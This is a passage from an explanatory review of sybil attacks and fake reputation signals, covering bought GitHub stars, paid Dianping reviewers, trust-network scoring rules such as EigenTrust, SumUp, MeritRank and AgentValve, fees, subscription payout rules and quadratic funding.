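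Sellers offer GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found prices from $0.10 to $1.62 per star in a sample of seven sellers in July 2024. Some stars come from bots and others from real people whom a seller pays. Users also star each other's projects through exchanges, and companies have offered gifts to anyone who stars their software. Exchanges and gifts are collusion rather than sybil attacks, but the star count on the page looks the same.

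The researchers searched the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns:

- In the low-activity pattern, an account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day and is never active again.
- In the lockstep pattern, a group of at least 50 accounts stars at least 10 of the same repositories. Each repository gets stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

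The lockstep pattern can reveal bought stars because of how sellers fill orders. A seller who promises 100 stars within days has to send many accounts to the same repository at about the same time, and then reuses those accounts for the next customer. It is therefore suspicious when the same 25 accounts star one repository after another together, even though a star from any one of them would be unremarkable.

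The search found about six million suspected fake stars, 4.93 million of them from the lockstep pattern. Fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal, so some repositories received these stars without buying any. To exclude them, the researchers kept only repositories where suspected stars made up most of the total in at least one month and more than a tenth overall. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The activity surged in 2024, and in July of that year, one in six repositories that received at least 50 stars that month had a suspected campaign.

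A minimum account age would have stopped only some of these accounts. The low-activity accounts, 32% of those in campaigns, were active for a single day by definition, but the lockstep accounts had been active for about as long as ordinary users who give stars. A rule against accounts that only give stars would have caught more, since stars made up about 96% of the largest group's activity. But nearly 15% of the accounts looked much more realistic, with stars making up only 29% of their activity and code uploads 40%. Some of these seemed to have filled artificial repositories to avoid suspicion, and the researchers could not distinguish others from real programmers.

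He and colleagues tested the method on a known malware campaign, where it detected 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. They could not directly measure how many of their suspects were innocent, so they checked how many GitHub had since deleted. By January 2025, 90% of the suspected repositories and 57% of the suspected accounts were gone, compared with 5% and 4% in random samples. The repository deletions are not conclusive evidence of fake stars, because GitHub would delete malware whether or not its stars were fake. GitHub had deleted 49% of the lockstep accounts. The rest may include innocent people, or accounts realistic enough to deceive GitHub. The researchers warn that their evidence is not enough to punish anyone, and that even a method with 99% precision would have wrongly accused about 180 repositories.

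Most of the repositories probably contained malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. One had 111 stars, at least 109 of which were suspected fakes, and its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. At the lowest listed price, the stars would have cost about $11. Such a project only needs to look trustworthy briefly, and 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days.

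Ordinary projects gained less from buying stars. In a statistical model of monthly stars, a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. A comparable increase in real stars was followed by a gain in real stars about five times as large. After two months, the association between past fake stars and new real ones turned slightly negative. The researchers suggest that buying stars becomes a liability, but they acknowledge that inexperienced or impatient developers may be more likely to buy stars and less likely to make software that people want.

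Only 78 of the repositories promoted by these campaigns appeared in an archive of GitHub's list of trending projects, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the ranking filters out most artificial popularity. The archive covers only five programming languages, so the true number is probably higher.

### Dianping's paid reviewers

GitHub counts stars from old and new accounts equally. Some platforms give more prominence to experienced users, which makes throwaway accounts less useful but raises the price of established ones. An early example is Dianping, a Chinese site for reviews of restaurants and other local businesses. It gave reviewers a level from 0 to 6 stars based on account age, number of reviews and other factors.

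Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter*, posed as reviewers for hire to learn how the trade worked. One organisation paid reviewers according to the level of their accounts.

| Reviewer's level | Pay per review |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 star | $0.30 |
| 2 stars | $0.75 |
| 3 stars | $1.50 |
| 4 stars | $3.74 |
| 5 or 6 stars | $5.98 |

Customers paid more for high-level accounts because Dianping was less likely to delete their reviews and more likely to show them on a business's front page. Some of these accounts belonged to ordinary members who usually wrote honest reviews but occasionally took paid jobs. Others were fake from the start, and their owners raised their level by filling in a profile and posting plausible, unpaid reviews. The researchers found instructions for doing this, and also found a three-star account priced at $6, which a buyer would earn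 back after four reviews.

A business that wanted reviews went to an agent, who passed the job to a leader, who recruited the reviewers. The leader either wrote the review or approved the reviewer's draft, and set the time for posting it. The leader paid the reviewer only if the review was still online after three to seven days, so reviewers had a reason to write something convincing enough that Dianping wouldn't remove it.

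Zheng and colleagues count all of these accounts as sybils because a leader directs them. But an honest member who sells an occasional review is a separate person with one account, and would pass a test designed to find people with several. That member's arrangement with the leader is closer to collusion.

The researchers collected 10.5 million Dianping reviews from January 2014 to June 2015. They identified more than 108,100 as fake, or about 1%, from 21,871 regular sybil accounts and 12,292 high-level ones, which they call elite. Each account posted an average of only about three fake reviews in that year and a half. Dianping's filter had caught less than 33.7% of the fake reviews. About 30% of cinemas had taken part in a campaign, compared with 7.7% of hotels and 5.5% of restaurants.

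Checking reviews one at a time would not have exposed the elite accounts, because most of their reviews were unpaid and some were honest. The researchers first looked for groups of accounts that reviewed the same businesses, then worked out when each campaign had started and ended. Anyone who reviewed the business in that period was a suspect, including customers who had just happened to eat there that week. To separate these customers from the campaign accounts, the researchers scored each user by how much they had taken part in campaigns. If 5% of honest reviews fell within a campaign by chance, an honest person with 40 reviews would have about two that did, and 15 would be much harder to explain by chance.

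The researchers then inspected a random sample of the suspects by hand and judged 90.7% of the sample to be elite sybil users. Dianping acknowledged the results, but the inspection relied on the researchers' own judgement of which accounts were fake. The researchers also found that watching the elite accounts alone would have revealed more than half of the campaigns within the first two weeks, so these accounts could serve as an early warning.

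## Trust networks that limit what extra accounts can gain

Tracing account owners can miss careful manipulators and accuse honest strangers. Other researchers measure how much trust accounts have received from the rest of the network, without trying to determine who owns them. They want a scoring rule that is sybil-proof, meaning nobody can gain by adding accounts, or at least sybil-tolerant, meaning the gain is limited no matter how many accounts someone adds.

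### Why equal treatment fails

Many reputation scores are symmetric, meaning that they depend only on the pattern of endorsements and not on which account is which. A count of likes is one example. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed that no symmetric score is sybil-proof, except useless ones that never rank one account above another.

The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose a network has 1,000 accounts, with Alice at the top of the ranking and Dana somewhere in the middle. Dana creates 1,000 new accounts, one for each existing account, and has them endorse each other exactly as the originals do. If Bob has given Alice three likes, Bob's copy gives Alice's copy three likes. Swapping the two identical halves of the network would leave the pattern of endorsements unchanged, so a symmetric rule has to give Alice and her copy the same score. Dana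 owns the copy, so she has moved from the middle of the ranking to a tie for first place, although no honest person has endorsed any of her new accounts.

The argument applies to any symmetric formula, so a more sophisticated one does not help. Fees can make the copy expensive, though. If the members have tipped each other $100,000 and the platform keeps 1% of each tip, copying all their tips would cost Dana $1,000. Copying likes or follows would cost her nothing beyond the accounts.

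The solution is to stop treating all accounts equally. The system picks one or more accounts as starting points, or roots, and counts only the trust that reaches an account from them. Nobody in the original half has endorsed anyone in Dana's copy, so every account in the copy scores zero. Cheng and Friedman describe a general family of such rules, based on paths and flows through the network, and the conditions under which they are sybil-proof.

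### A random walk that starts from trusted accounts

One of the best-known rules with roots is EigenTrust, from *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered requests with fake files. Each user rates every download as good or bad and, for each supplier, subtracts the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones. The user then ignores negative totals and divides each remaining total by their sum. If Alice's total is four for Bob and one for Erin, she gives Bob 80% of her trust and Erin 20%. Without the division, a malicious user could give a friend outsized trust by claiming a million good downloads from them.

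The algorithm then calculates where a random walker would spend its time. The walker starts at a root and moves from account to account, choosing each next step in proportion to the trust given, so from Alice it goes to Bob 80% of the time. At every step there is also a fixed probability *a* that it jumps back to a root. An account's score is the share of time that the walker spends there:

t_j = (1 − a) × Σ c_ij t_i + a × p_j.

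Here *t_j* is the score of account *j*, *c_ij* is the fraction of account *i*'s trust that goes to *j*, and *p_j* is the chance that a restart lands on *j*, which is zero for all accounts except the roots. An endorsement counts for more if it comes from an account with a high score. Personalised PageRank uses the same kind of walk but starts it from the user requesting the scores, so two users can see different scores for the same account.

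Two colluding accounts can trap the walker by endorsing only each other. Suppose *a* is 15% and the walker has just reached Dana. If she has endorsed honest people, it moves on and may not come back before the next restart, so she gets one visit. If she has endorsed only her second account, which endorses only her, the walker bounces between them until it restarts. Dana can then expect

1 + 0.85² + 0.85⁴ + … ≈ 3.6 visits,

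and the two accounts together get 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Without restarts, the walker would never leave. Kamvar and colleagues added them to break up such groups, but a small *a* still leaves the group a large gain. As Tran, Min and colleagues point out in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, an attacker can multiply a score by up to 1/a.

The restarts also cap the total trust Dana's accounts can hold. If 5% of walks reach one of her accounts before restarting, together they can hold at most 5% of all the trust, however many there are, because the walker can stay among them only until that walk ends. If each of those walks had visited her accounts only once, Dana would have had 0.75%.

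Raising the restart probability *a* lowers the gain from extra accounts, but it also keeps honest trust from spreading as far. When *a* is 15%, about 52% of walks last at least four steps. When it is 40%, only 13% do, so good authors far from the roots would get very low scores.

In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) tested the trap in a simulated marketplace with 100 attackers. One sybil account measurably raised an attacker's EigenTrust score, and 50 sybil accounts more than doubled it. Extra sybils help because they reduce the share of the attacker's endorsements that go to honest users, which makes the walker less likely to escape. When the sybils did not endorse the attacker in return, the attacker's score fell.

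Traupman concludes that the EigenTrust paper is wrong to claim that its algorithm resists collusion. Kamvar and colleagues had reported that the algorithm greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70% of users belonged to a malicious group. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kamvar and colleagues measured the files that people received, while Traupman measured the attackers' scores. A doubled score can still be too low to attract many downloads, but it doubles the payment from a reward fund that pays in proportion to scores.

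Traupman also found that EigenTrust scores grow with the number of good ratings, while bad ratings count only as a lack of trust. A busy seller who regularly cheats can therefore outrank an honest new one. His remedy, Relative Rank, compares each user's score with the best scores among users with about as many ratings.

### Trust as a flow

Maximum flow treats trust like water in pipes. Each link between accounts has a capacity, and an account's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the root at once. Suppose Alice is the root and the network contains these links.

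| From | To | Units of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Erin | 12 |
| Alice | Frank | 8 |
| Erin | Dana | 6 |
| Frank | Dana | 4 |
| Dana | Each of 50 sybil accounts | 1,000 |

At most 6 units can reach Dana through Erin and 4 through Frank, so her score is 10. Her claim to trust each sybil with 1,000 units makes no difference, because everything they receive must first pass through the links from Erin and Frank. These two links form a cut, a set of links that separates one part of a network from another. The flow across a cut cannot exceed its total capacity, so even if Dana added a million accounts on her side, they would receive at most 10 units between them. She can raise that limit only by gaining more trust from honest people.

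This limit applies to the accounts' combined score only if the system calculates a single flow to all of them. If it calculates each score separately, each of Dana's 51 accounts scores 10, and a fund that pays by score would credit her with 510. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) calls this a parallel attack.

Whether maximum flow is sybil-proof therefore depends on what counts as a gain. None of Dana's accounts can score more than she did alone, which is enough if a buyer looks up one seller at a time, but not if each account can vote or collect a reward. Similarly, *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) re-examines a 2011 proof that certain reputation systems could not prevent highly profitable sybil attacks, and finds that the result no longer holds under a more rigorous definition of the attacker's benefit.

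### SumUp's limit on votes

Tran and colleagues' vote-counting system, SumUp, solves the problem of separate scores by calculating one flow for everyone who voted on a post. A trusted vote collector gathers the votes through the links of a social network, and each vote uses one unit of capacity on every link along its path.

If every link had a capacity of one, Dana could get at most one vote through each attack edge, a link of trust from an honest user to one of her accounts. But the collector would also get at most one vote through each of its own links, and the median user in the YouTube network that the researchers tested had only two. SumUp therefore gives the links near the collector more capacity:

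1. The collector takes a number of tickets, *C*, roughly equal to the number of honest votes on the post.
2. It divides them equally among its neighbours. Each neighbour keeps one ticket and divides the rest among its own neighbours further out, and so on until the tickets run out.
3. Each link gets a capacity equal to the number of tickets that went along it, plus one.
4. The system looks for a path with unused capacity from each voter to the collector, and counts the vote if it finds one.

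With six tickets and two neighbours, for example, each neighbour gets three, keeps one and passes on two. If a neighbour has three outward links, one of them gets no ticket and has a capacity of one. Every link beyond the tickets' reach also has a capacity of one, so an attack edge there can carry only one vote, however many accounts are behind it.

Nobody knows in advance how many honest votes a post will get. SumUp starts with 100 tickets and doubles the number until the votes it collects come to less than half of *C*. For a well-connected network of *n* users with attack edges in random places, Tran and colleagues prove that the expected number of false votes per attack edge is

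1 + O((C/n) log C).

The number of false votes per attack edge stays close to one if only a small share of users vote. SybilLimit, an earlier system that decides which accounts to admit, would let through 10 to 30 per attack edge in a network of a million users.

The researchers simulated attacks on the friendship networks of YouTube (446,000 users) and Flickr (1.53 million), and on an artificial network of three million users. They added ten attackers, each trusted by ten random honest users, which made 100 attack edges. Even when a tenth of the honest users voted, the attackers got an average of about one vote per attack edge. SumUp counted over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted, and over 80% when a tenth did.

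A hundred false votes matter little to a post with 4,000 honest votes, but they would easily outnumber the honest votes on a post with 30. The attackers can also cast them again on every other post. Real attackers would not choose their victims at random. An attack edge right next to the collector could carry a large share of *C*, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge.

SumUp addresses both problems with feedback. When the collector discovers that a vote was malicious, for instance because the file it recommended contained a virus, SumUp penalises every link on the vote's path, since Dana could replace the account if only the voter were penalised. The penalty is 1/c for a link of capacity *c*, so it is largest for low-capacity links far from the collector. Each extra point of penalty cuts a link's relative share of tickets to a fifth, and SumUp removes the link once the total exceeds five, which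 for a link of capacity one happens at the sixth malicious vote. Honest users behind a penalised link can lose their votes too, so SumUp slowly restores the links it has removed.

The researchers also ran SumUp on past votes from the news site Digg, where it flagged hundreds of articles that Digg had marked as popular. They checked a sample by hand and estimated that at least half of the flagged articles showed strong evidence of a sybil attack. The rest may have been popular for honest reasons.

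### MeritRank's decay rules

SumUp limits votes on one post at a time. Nasrulin and colleagues wanted to limit the total reputation that a person can accumulate in an online organisation that pays members according to their scores. They conjecture that no reputation system can at once be fully sybil-resistant, work without trusted parties and evaluate every kind of contribution. Their system, MeritRank, is not fully resistant. It allows some gain from sybil accounts but keeps the ratio of that gain to the reputation earned by honest work below a constant, no matter how many accounts a person creates.

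The design responds to three arrangements of fake accounts. A ring traps the random walker of personalised PageRank. A chain works against hitting time, a variant that counts only whether a walk reaches an account and ignores repeat visits, because one walk can reach many accounts in a row. A fan of separate accounts works against maximum flow, as in Dana's case. MeritRank combines several rules:

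- Relative feedback divides each endorsement by the total that the endorser has given. If Dana endorses 50 sybils equally, each gets 2% of her endorsement, so together they receive no more than one would.
- Transitivity decay ends the walk with probability α at every step. With α at 0.4, a walker that reaches Dana has a 60% chance of reaching the first sybil in her chain, 36% of reaching the second and so on. Even an endless chain adds only 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1.5 times her own score.
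- Connectivity decay multiplies an account's score by 1 − β if nearly all the walks that reach it pass through one other account. All of Dana's sybils are behind her own account, so a β of 0.5 would halve the 1.5 to 0.75.
- Epoch decay reduces the weight of old feedback, so that nobody can live off an old reputation.

The test of these rules used three years of posts, likes and votes from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that manages a cryptocurrency. By the end, the network had 2,057 users and 35,853 links. Each week, the walks started from the ten users with the highest scores. One of these ten was the attacker in a simulation of repeated sybil attacks, which is a severe test because some walks already start from the attacker.

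Transitivity decay limited the gain from adding accounts, and connectivity decay reduced that gain further. The random-walk methods resisted the attacks better than maximum flow did. Connectivity decay also changed honest users' scores less than transitivity decay did, but the researchers measured the change against the scores without decay, which are not necessarily right. The paper reports that a β of zero eliminated the attacker's gains, but in its formula zero applies no penalty, so the intended value is probably one.

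Epoch decay, which fades old feedback, made the attacks more profitable. It gives new feedback relatively more weight, and an attacker can produce new feedback from new accounts every week. Discounting old tips to keep a ranking fresh could have the same effect.

Dana could probably avoid the connectivity penalty by earning honest endorsements on two accounts and connecting all her sybils to both, so that no single account lies on nearly all the walks. The simulations used real users but invented attacks, and the paper does not report testing this one.

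### Payments that reserve trust

A score does not limit how much a person who relies on it can lose. An AI agent that sees a seller has 95 points out of 100 cannot tell from that score whether to risk $5 or $5,000. *AgentValve*, a design from October 2026, measures trust in money and allows a payment only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller.

Suppose the units in the earlier table are dollars and Alice wants to pay Dana $10. Software outside the blockchain finds a route, with $6 through Erin and $4 through Frank. A program on the blockchain checks the route, transfers the money and reserves that much trust on each link. Nobody can use the reserved trust for another payment until Alice reports on the purchase, which prevents the parallel attack. If she tries to buy from one of Dana's sybils before then, the program rejects the payment because the links from Erin and Frank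 are full.

What happens next depends on Alice's feedback:

- If it is positive, the program releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth $10 from Alice to Dana.
- If it is neutral, or if Alice misses the deadline, the program releases the trust and adds nothing.
- If it is negative, the reserved trust disappears permanently, though Alice does not get her money back.

At any moment, honest buyers can lose no more to a group of dishonest sellers than the total trust that honest accounts extend to that group. The same cut argument proves this. Every payment from an honest buyer to the group has to cross a link from an honest account to a dishonest one, and no two payments can use the same unit of trust.

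The researchers tested this on a network of 1,055 accounts built from Ethereum payments between January and August 2026. They chose five groups of accounts to play the attacker and added up to 10,000 sybils to each. Two simpler rules, which set the spending limit by the number or value of positive ratings, allowed 10,000 times as much spending with 10,000 sybils as with one. AgentValve's limit did not change. This shows that the software behaves as the proof requires. However, the researchers fixed in advance how much trust each group received from outside, so the test does not measure how hard it is for an attacker to get that trust, which is the real difficulty.

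The bound also limits losses only at any one moment, not over time. If Alice doesn't recognise before the deadline that Dana cheated her, the $10 of trust becomes available again and Dana can repeat the fraud. A dishonest seller can also build up trust before exploiting it. If Dana delivers $1,000 of good work and receives positive feedback for all of it, her customers' trust in her grows by $1,000.

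Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest accounts. Dana could do this by buying something through a route of honest accounts and leaving negative feedback. To get such a route, she usually needs to have paid honest sellers and rated them positively. If routes can have at most *H* links, each dollar she has paid those sellers lets her destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between honest accounts. In the Ethereum network, the average damage peaked at $3.60 per dollar, with routes of up to eight links. On an artificial chain of 16 links, it reached the maximum of $15. If a seller refunds Dana, she keeps the trust that her payment created, so her true cost may be lower. She can also block other people's payments by repeatedly reserving trust and letting the deadline pass.

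At the prices the paper assumes, a payment over a direct link costs $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. A route with eight links costs $0.11 to $0.56, and feedback costs a few cents more. Direct links would be common, since 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data were between accounts that had dealt with each other before. But the average x402 payment on Base was $0.32, so even the direct-link fee would add about 13% to 66%. These are Ethereum prices, and AgentValve would probably be cheaper on Base.

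### What newcomers lose

All of these rules give little to an account that nobody trusts yet, partly by design. Kamvar and colleagues required that a new account bring no advantage, because otherwise people with bad reputations would start again under another name. But honest newcomers look the same as Dana's sybils. Stokkink and co-authors argue that nobody could begin to work under a strict model, in which reputation starts from nothing, and that real systems have to relax it, for example by giving well-known participants some credit at the start.

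Under SumUp, one link from an honest user can be enough to get a newcomer's vote counted. MeritRank's connectivity decay is harsher, because a newcomer with a single sponsor looks the same as a sybil behind its owner and receives the same penalty.

AgentValve lets a new seller pay a non-refundable fee of, say, $10 to receive a link worth $10 from one of the roots. Dana can do this too, but splitting the fee among a hundred accounts gets her no more trust than paying it for one. If her first victim reports the fraud, she has stolen only as much as she paid, but she can steal more if her victims don't report it. The system must prevent her from recovering the fee, for instance by destroying the money.

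Established accounts can also have too little trust between them. On the Ethereum network, the researchers tried 100 payments of up to about $12 between accounts connected by at least one path. The table gives the results for three settings of the route limits, which reduce the cost of checking a route.

| Longest route | Most routes per payment | Accepted | Refused because of the route limits | Refused for lack of trust |
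|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 1 | 13 | 43 | 44 |
| 6 links | 4 | 41 | 15 | 44 |
| 10 links | 8 | 50 | 6 | 44 |

Even the most permissive setting refused half of these payments, though it accepted all of them in an artificial network of 8,192 accounts with six links each. The researchers expect real markets to become denser as they grow, but a market that refuses half of its early payments may not grow enough for that to happen.

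### Who chooses the roots

The protection against copied networks comes entirely from the roots, so somebody has to choose them well. Kamvar and colleagues suggest a very small number, such as the network's designers, and warn that none may belong to a malicious group. AgentValve assumes that its roots are honest. If a root joined Dana, the bound would still hold mathematically, but that root would no longer be on the honest side of the cut, and Dana could freely obtain links from it to her accounts.

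Roots also have more reputation to sell than other users. In Traupman's simulations, sybils that a root had created and endorsed scored nine times as high on average as those of an ordinary user, while the root's own score fell by only about 5%. He calls this power an invitation to corruption. He also argues that EigenTrust counts as symmetric because its roots are the same for every user. That seems too strict, since a rule that favours certain named accounts doesn't treat all accounts alike, and Dana's copy of the network would get nothing from it. His experiments do show that roots alone don't make a rule sybil-proof.

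MeritRank's experiments chose the roots by score, which avoids a permanent elite but lets a successful manipulator become a root. Alternatively, every user can be their own root, as in personalised PageRank and one of SumUp's two modes. Users then don't have to trust roots chosen centrally, and an attacker who deceives one person gains little influence over the rest. But each user gets a different ranking, while a reward fund or a model that serves everybody needs one set of scores. To produce a single ranking, SumUp relies on collectors chosen in advance.

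*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a system that limits the harm each malicious user can do in repeated dealings. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at the same time, including groups with incompatible tastes. Because the limit is per user, someone with 100 accounts could presumably do more harm than someone with one, unless new accounts are hard to get.

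### Trust that people sell or give away

All the bounds depend on honest people being careful about whom they trust. Tran and colleagues assume that a link takes human effort to establish and often reflects a relationship outside the network. That may be true of close friends, but many people on social networks accept requests from strangers. If Dana writes to 10,000 users and 2% accept, she has 200 attack edges. SumUp counts links from at most three users to any one account, on the assumption that each person is easier to deceive once several others have been. Dana can avoid this limit by spreading the 200 links over 67 accounts.

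She can also buy trust. Owners of established accounts on Dianping sold reviews, and people might sell endorsements as readily. Under SumUp, one purchased link gives her about one vote on each post until the collector notices. If links cost $5, 100 votes on a post would cost $500, and she could reuse the same links on the next post. A trust network replaces the price of an account, which is close to zero, with the price of an honest person's endorsement. The protection depends on that second price, which none of these studies measured.

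Collusion between real people is harder to limit. A forum post, *Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem*, describes groups of distinct people who endorse each other's worthless work. All of them would pass an identity check. If a group receives little trust from outside, the cut limits it just as it limits Dana's sybils, because the calculation does not depend on whether the accounts are fake. But if its members have earned good reputations elsewhere, the trust has already crossed the cut, and they can pass it to each other. DEGEN's highest-ranked users, who could still trade their allowances, were in this position.

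## Fees, payout rules and identity checks

An operator can also discourage false signals by charging for each signal, changing how it divides rewards, or limiting each person to one account. None of these methods requires working out who trusts whom.

### Fees that the attacker cannot recover

*Feedback Based Reputation on Top of the Bitcoin Blockchain* (Carboni, 2015) proposed ratings that cost money. Suppose Alice pays Dana 0.1 bitcoin for 1,000 video conversions. Dana then prepares a voucher, a second Bitcoin transaction that pays a vote fee of 3% of the price, or 0.003 bitcoin. She can also offer Alice an incentive of, say, 0.01 bitcoin. The voucher becomes valid only if Alice signs it too, which she should do if satisfied. The vote fee goes to whichever Bitcoin miner records the voucher, and Dana's service gains 0.003 points of reputation.

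If Dana buys from herself, she gets the price back but loses the vote fee, so her score can rise only as fast as she pays fees. Carboni admits this is much like paying for advertising, and that reputation should reflect customers' sincere opinions. He suggests giving more weight to customers with good reputations, which would turn the system into a trust network.

The incentive also makes false ratings cheaper than honest ones. Dana gives up 0.013 bitcoin for a real customer's rating but only 0.003 for her own, because the other 0.01 returns to her second account. If she is a miner, she may also recover the vote fee. Carboni considers this very unlikely on a large network, but Dana could keep the voucher private until she records it in a block of her own.

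A fee has another weakness if the platform also pays a reward in proportion to tips. Suppose the platform adds five cents to every dollar tipped. To make self-payment unprofitable, the fee would have to destroy about five cents of every dollar. That would cancel the reward for honest authors too, so the platform might as well not offer one. Fees are more useful for protecting a ranking, where honest authors can still benefit from being placed higher.

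Small tips are difficult to protect with any fee. A 3% fee on a thousand false tips of two cents, the historical average for a zap, would cost an attacker only 60 cents. A minimum charge of one cent per tip would raise that to $10, but it would also take half of every honest two-cent tip. Carboni describes a similar dilemma for free services. They generate no vote fee and therefore no reputation, but a minimum fee would make providers pay for ratings of something they give away.

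A system can make people use up resources other than money. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) uses "resource burning" to mean any verifiable consumption of a resource, such as computing power or the human effort of solving a CAPTCHA. Locking up coins, as Steemit's voters did, does not count, because the owner still has them afterwards. The burden on honest people can be large. The paper cites an estimate that people spent 150,000 hours a day on CAPTCHAs in 2012.

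To reduce that burden, Gupta and colleagues suggest raising the cost of posting a review only during an attack. A program estimates how many recent reviews are spam, and the site sets the cost accordingly. They conjecture from a preliminary analysis that the amount an attack adds to honest users' costs would grow roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the attacker's rate of spending. An attacker spending at eight times the rate would then add about four times as much to those costs.

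They have a firmer result for limiting the share of false accounts in a network. If J honest accounts join per day, their total cost is on the order of

J + √(TJ).

With 100 honest newcomers and an attacker who spends 10,000 units a day, that comes to 1,100 units, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that the rate of honest arrivals does not change too abruptly. Gupta and colleagues concede that resource burning is still too expensive for most systems. For reviews, an attacker could also post slowly enough to keep the cost low.

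### Dividing a subscription pool

Changing the payout rule can remove an attacker's profit without charging honest users more. Suppose 100 people each pay $10 a month for a music service and play ten songs. An attacker also pays $10, uploads a song and plays it 1,000 times. If the service keeps nothing for itself and divides the $1,010 in proportion to plays, the attacker's song has half of the 2,000 plays and earns $505. If the service divides each listener's fee among the artists that listener played, the attacker gets back at most $10.

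In September 2024, US authorities charged the musician Michael Smith with using more than a thousand bot accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, and alleged that he collected over $10 million in royalties. The bots had paid subscriptions, but each one brought in more than it cost. Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, take this case as their starting point and define three properties that a payout rule should have:

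- Under a fraud-proof rule, adding *k* fake listeners raises the income of any group of artists by no more than *k* subscription fees.
- Under a bribery-proof rule, changing what *k* existing listeners play also raises that income by no more than *k* fees.
- Under a sybil-proof rule, artists cannot increase their total income by splitting their plays among several artist accounts.

Their third property concerns only artists' accounts, while the first covers false listeners. The table shows which rules have each property.

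| Rule | How it divides the money | Fraud-proof | Bribery-proof | Sybil-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalProp | By share of all plays | No | No | Yes |
| UserProp | Each listener's fee, by that listener's plays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UserEQ | Each listener's fee, equally among the artists played | Yes | Yes | No |
| ScaledUserProp | Like UserProp, but with less from people who listen little | Yes | Yes | Yes |

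UserProp and UserEQ limit fraud because no listener can direct more than one fee. UserEQ fails the third test because it splits each fee equally among the artists a listener plays, so an artist can get more by using several names. If a listener plays Alice and Bob, each gets half of the fee, but if Bob had released the songs of his that the listener plays under nine names, he would get nine tenths.

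Major streaming services use GlobalProp, according to the court documents that Ghosh and colleagues cite. A service could keep this rule and try to remove the cheats by looking for a small group of artists whose income exceeds what it would have cost to create the listeners behind it. The researchers prove that finding such a group is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. This result concerns the worst case, so a service may still catch many real frauds by simpler means.

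Fraud-proof rules pay very different amounts per play. Under UserProp, a listener's only play of the month earns the song $10, while each play by a listener who plays 1,000 songs earns one cent. Ghosh and colleagues prove that any rule that keeps the ratio between the highest and lowest pay per play below a fixed limit is neither fraud-proof nor bribery-proof.

They designed ScaledUserProp to reduce the inequality by taking more of the platform's cut from people who listen little. The share of each listener's fee that goes to artists is

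min(γ × number of plays, 1),

with γ chosen so that the total equals what the platform owes artists. In tests on the histories of about 583,000 listeners, Ghosh and colleagues found that this rule was the fairest of the three fraud-proof ones unless the platform's cut was very small. UserEQ was the least fair.

ScaledUserProp returns more money to the attacker than UserProp does. If the service in the example keeps 30%, UserProp returns $7 of the attacker's $10. Under ScaledUserProp, the 100 ordinary listeners contribute $6.97 each and the attacker's entire $10 goes to the attacker's song. The attacker makes no profit, as the proof requires, but gets the 1,000 plays for free, which is enough for someone who wants a higher place in the charts.

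Bribery can still be profitable under all these rules, because the definition assumes that the attacker covers the listener's whole subscription. A person who already subscribes might agree to play only Dana's song for $2, and UserProp would then pay Dana $10 if the platform took no cut. The rules also do not address fake artists who attract real listeners, and the researchers deliberately exclude AI-generated music from their analysis.

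A similar rule could divide a fund for tips, as long as users pay into it. DEGEN also limited how much each user could direct, but its users could trade tips at a profit because they had not paid for their allowances. Dividing the money fairly also does not correct other uses of the data. If a recommender learned from total plays, the attacker's song would still account for half of them. If the recommender gave each listener the same total weight, the song's share would fall to one in 101.

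### Quadratic matching

Some funds deliberately reward a project for having many supporters. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a rule now known as quadratic funding. If people give a project c₁, c₂ and so on, it receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

and a sponsor pays the difference between F and the gifts. One gift of $100 counts as $100. A hundred gifts of $1 count as (100 × 1)² = $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

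Quadratic funding addresses the free-rider problem. People give too little to projects that benefit everyone, such as open-source software, because each donor bears the whole cost of a gift but gets only a small part of the benefit. If 100 people have given $1 each and one of them adds a cent, the project receives about a dollar more, so even someone who gets one hundredth of the benefit has a reason to give. Buterin and colleagues prove that this leads to the ideal level of funding under standard economic assumptions, if donors ignore their own share of the sponsor's bill.

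They also assume that the organisers can tell people apart. Otherwise, Dana can split $100 among 100 accounts, give it all to her own project and receive $10,000. In general, splitting a gift among *n* accounts multiplies the payout by *n*.

A sponsor with a limited budget can pay a weighted average of the quadratic amount and the plain sum of the gifts. With a weight of 1% on the quadratic amount, Dana's 100 gifts bring in $100 + $99 = $199, a profit of $99. With 1,000 accounts giving ten cents each, her profit would be $999. The sponsor can lower the weight further to stay within budget, but honest projects then get less matching money too.

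Quadratic voting has the same weakness. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculates how much money an attacker would need to match the honest votes in five cryptocurrency organisations. At Uniswap under quadratic voting, an attacker would need $74,900 spread across many wallets, about 1/4,000 of the amount needed when votes are proportional to coins. The same money in a single wallet would provide only 0.38% of the votes needed.

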